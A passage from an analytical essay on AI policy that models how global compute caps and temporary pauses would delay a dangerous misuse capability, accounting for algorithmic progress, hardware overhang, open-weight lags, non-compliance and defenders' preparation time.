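The 68-month delay is so long because the cap is assumed to also halve the yearly gain from research, from 3× to 1.5×. That could happen if many improvements help only in ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

Some algorithmic progress could continue during a pause, because many improvements take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on operations set at the number used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model.

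Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. The compute needed is also rising by about 2.5× a year, and on that trend a typical improvement would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028. But that is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A cap at the current frontier level would therefore hardly restrict such experiments, and researchers who ran short would look for ideas that take less compute to test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving.

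Algorithmic progress therefore seems more likely to stay near its old rate under such a cap than to fall to 1.5×. Slowing it that much would probably take limits on research or on the total supply of chips. If the supply of chips froze and research slowed as in the model Whitfill and colleagues use, the frontier would need about 13 years to make one normal year's progress. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any data, but it suggests why some supporters of a pause want to stop chip production.

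### Temporary pauses

Most proposed pauses are temporary. A pause of P months can delay the capability by at most P months. Once the leading labs restart, they need at most T more months to reach the capability, and open-weight models reach it L months later.

The delay is shorter than P if developers make some progress during the pause. With a worldwide cap, they make P/s months' worth, so

delay = P × (1 − 1/s)

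A 12-month cap would delay the capability by about seven months if algorithms improve 3× a year, and by five months if they improve 10×. A complete halt to training and research would delay it by the full 12 months.

All this assumes that compute starts growing again from where it stopped. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they can use them for much larger training runs as soon as it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab whose compute doubles every six months, including during the pause. After a 12-month halt, the next small advance comes 12 months late. But Gan's formula implies that a milestone that would have taken 18 months without a pause comes only about five months late, because the added compute lets the lab catch up.

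For a 12-month worldwide cap with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, the delay depends on how much larger training runs become when the cap ends:

| Immediate increase in training compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 1.49×, one year's improvement in chip performance per dollar | 5 months |
| 2.5×, one year's growth in AI chip sales | 3 months |
| 5×, one year's normal growth in training compute | none |

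Even with a fivefold increase, companies would need some months to train the first new models. They could achieve an increase that large only if they had kept building data centres, since a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

### Arguments about catch-up growth

People call this stored-up potential an overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (August 2023) distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it would make a pause less useful than it seems. People often confuse the two, but a shorter delay supports only the weaker one.

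In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argues that even if a pause were lifted gradually, the hardware that developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without the pause. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown faster than Belrose assumed. At the recent rate, it would increase about 54-fold in a decade, rather than 16-fold.

There is little historical evidence for a sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. In that case, the Second World War interrupted attempts on the land speed record. The record rose rapidly from 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft, but didn't quite return to its old trend.

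AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For instance, scientists paused experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, then resumed them under strict guidelines. Investors and skilled people also leave a field that might stay closed, and chipmakers have less reason to improve their products when a major customer stops buying.

A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be different because its main constraint might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The argument about demand for chips also seems weak for a pause that covers only training. AI companies would still need chips to serve their customers, and could use many of the same chips for training afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's bill for computing and data centres was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and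 its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

Leicht points out in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little overhang at present, because new techniques have arrived at about the time the hardware could support them. A long pause could create one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that if the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China collapsed in 2033, a burst of AI systems improving themselves would run 25 times faster than it otherwise would have. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, the burst would run about 600 times faster. Unused methods would accumulate along with the stored chips, because companies would have to publish new algorithms even if they weren't allowed to use them. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all of these algorithms at once.

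Some catch-up seems likely for a pause of about a year, so a worldwide cap of that length might delay the capability by three to five months. At 3× a year, the most we could expect is the full seven months.

### What happens to preparation time

Under a worldwide cap, the leading closed models improve more slowly but still reach the capability first. Defenders still have about six months to prepare with the closed model, provided the lag stays the same. The lag could shrink, because open-weight developers could keep adding compute until they reached the cap. A developer that started with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and increased it fivefold a year would reach the cap in 17 months. If it also learned to use that compute as well as the leaders do, both would reach the capability after about 30 months. The delay would then be 12 months instead of 18, and defenders would have no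 time to prepare.

In a lasting labs-only pause, defenders have no time to prepare, however much the followers slow down, because the first model with the capability is open-weight. A temporary pause can leave them some time. If the labs stop for three months and the followers don't slow down, closed models reach the capability at month 15 and open-weight models at month 18, so defenders have three months to prepare. If the labs stop for six months or more, defenders have no time to prepare.

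If the followers do slow down, the labs can keep their lead. With s = 2 and a 12-month pause, the labs reach the capability at month 24 and the followers at month 30, so the usual six-month lead remains.

### Changing the other assumptions

A single threshold is a simplification, because a model that helps a trained microbiologist may be less advanced than one that can guide a novice, so the two dangers have different values of T. The delay is proportional to T, so a pause delays the closest dangers least. A worldwide cap with 3× algorithmic progress would delay a capability three months away by about four months, and one a year away by 18 months. Attackers may also get part of the way with better tools and longer runs on existing models. Covering half the distance this way would halve the delay.

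Progress may also be uneven, because the capability may depend on a particular discovery. A labs-only pause could postpone the capability for many years if only a frontier lab would have made that discovery, but it might cause no delay if an open-weight developer makes the discovery first.

In the model, somebody always publishes the weights. If the leading open-weight developers stopped doing so, people would have no new weights to download, whatever the frontier labs did. A ban on releasing weights could therefore delay misuse longer than any pause in the table, but only by people who can't steal a closed model or get past its safeguards.

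Those people gain access when the first closed model appears, so a pause at the leading labs can delay them. Without a pause, a spy agency able to steal weights would have the capability after 12 months. If the labs stopped and the followers kept their pace, the agency would have to wait for the open-weight model at month 18. The pause would therefore delay the agency by six months, though it wouldn't delay an ordinary criminal at all.

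Finally, the worldwide cap assumes that everyone complies. Cheating gets easier with time, and a hidden developer that kept adding compute could reach the capability long before those that complied, although it might hesitate to publish weights that would prove it had cheated.

In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, both stop capability research but keep adding compute. If the follower secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed a year later, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. As the pause continues, the other country has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

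The payoffs behind these dates are invented, but they show why a pause meant to last may end early. Under a worldwide cap with 3× algorithmic progress, closed models would take almost 30 months to reach the capability. If the cap collapsed after 19 months, the delay would be at most 11 months instead of 18.

### From delay to harm

A longer delay doesn't always reduce harm further. Suppose hospitals and power companies start today and need 24 months to protect themselves from attacks that use an open-weight model. Without a pause, the model is released at month 18 and they are exposed for six months. A pause that delays the release by six months removes that exposure, and a longer delay gives them no extra protection.

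Now suppose the work takes 12 months but can't start until defenders have a model with the capability, as with software flaws that only such a model can find. Without a pause, defenders start at month 12 and finish at month 24, so attackers have six months to use the open-weight model against unprotected systems. Under the worldwide cap, every date moves later by the same amount, so the exposure is still six months. In a lasting labs-only pause with s = 2, attackers and defenders both get the model at month 30, and defenders finish at month 42. Attackers get the model a year later than they would without a pause, but the exposure lasts 12 months instead of six.

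If defenders never finish preparing, a 12-month delay prevents a year of attacks that depend on the new capability but doesn't make later ones less likely.
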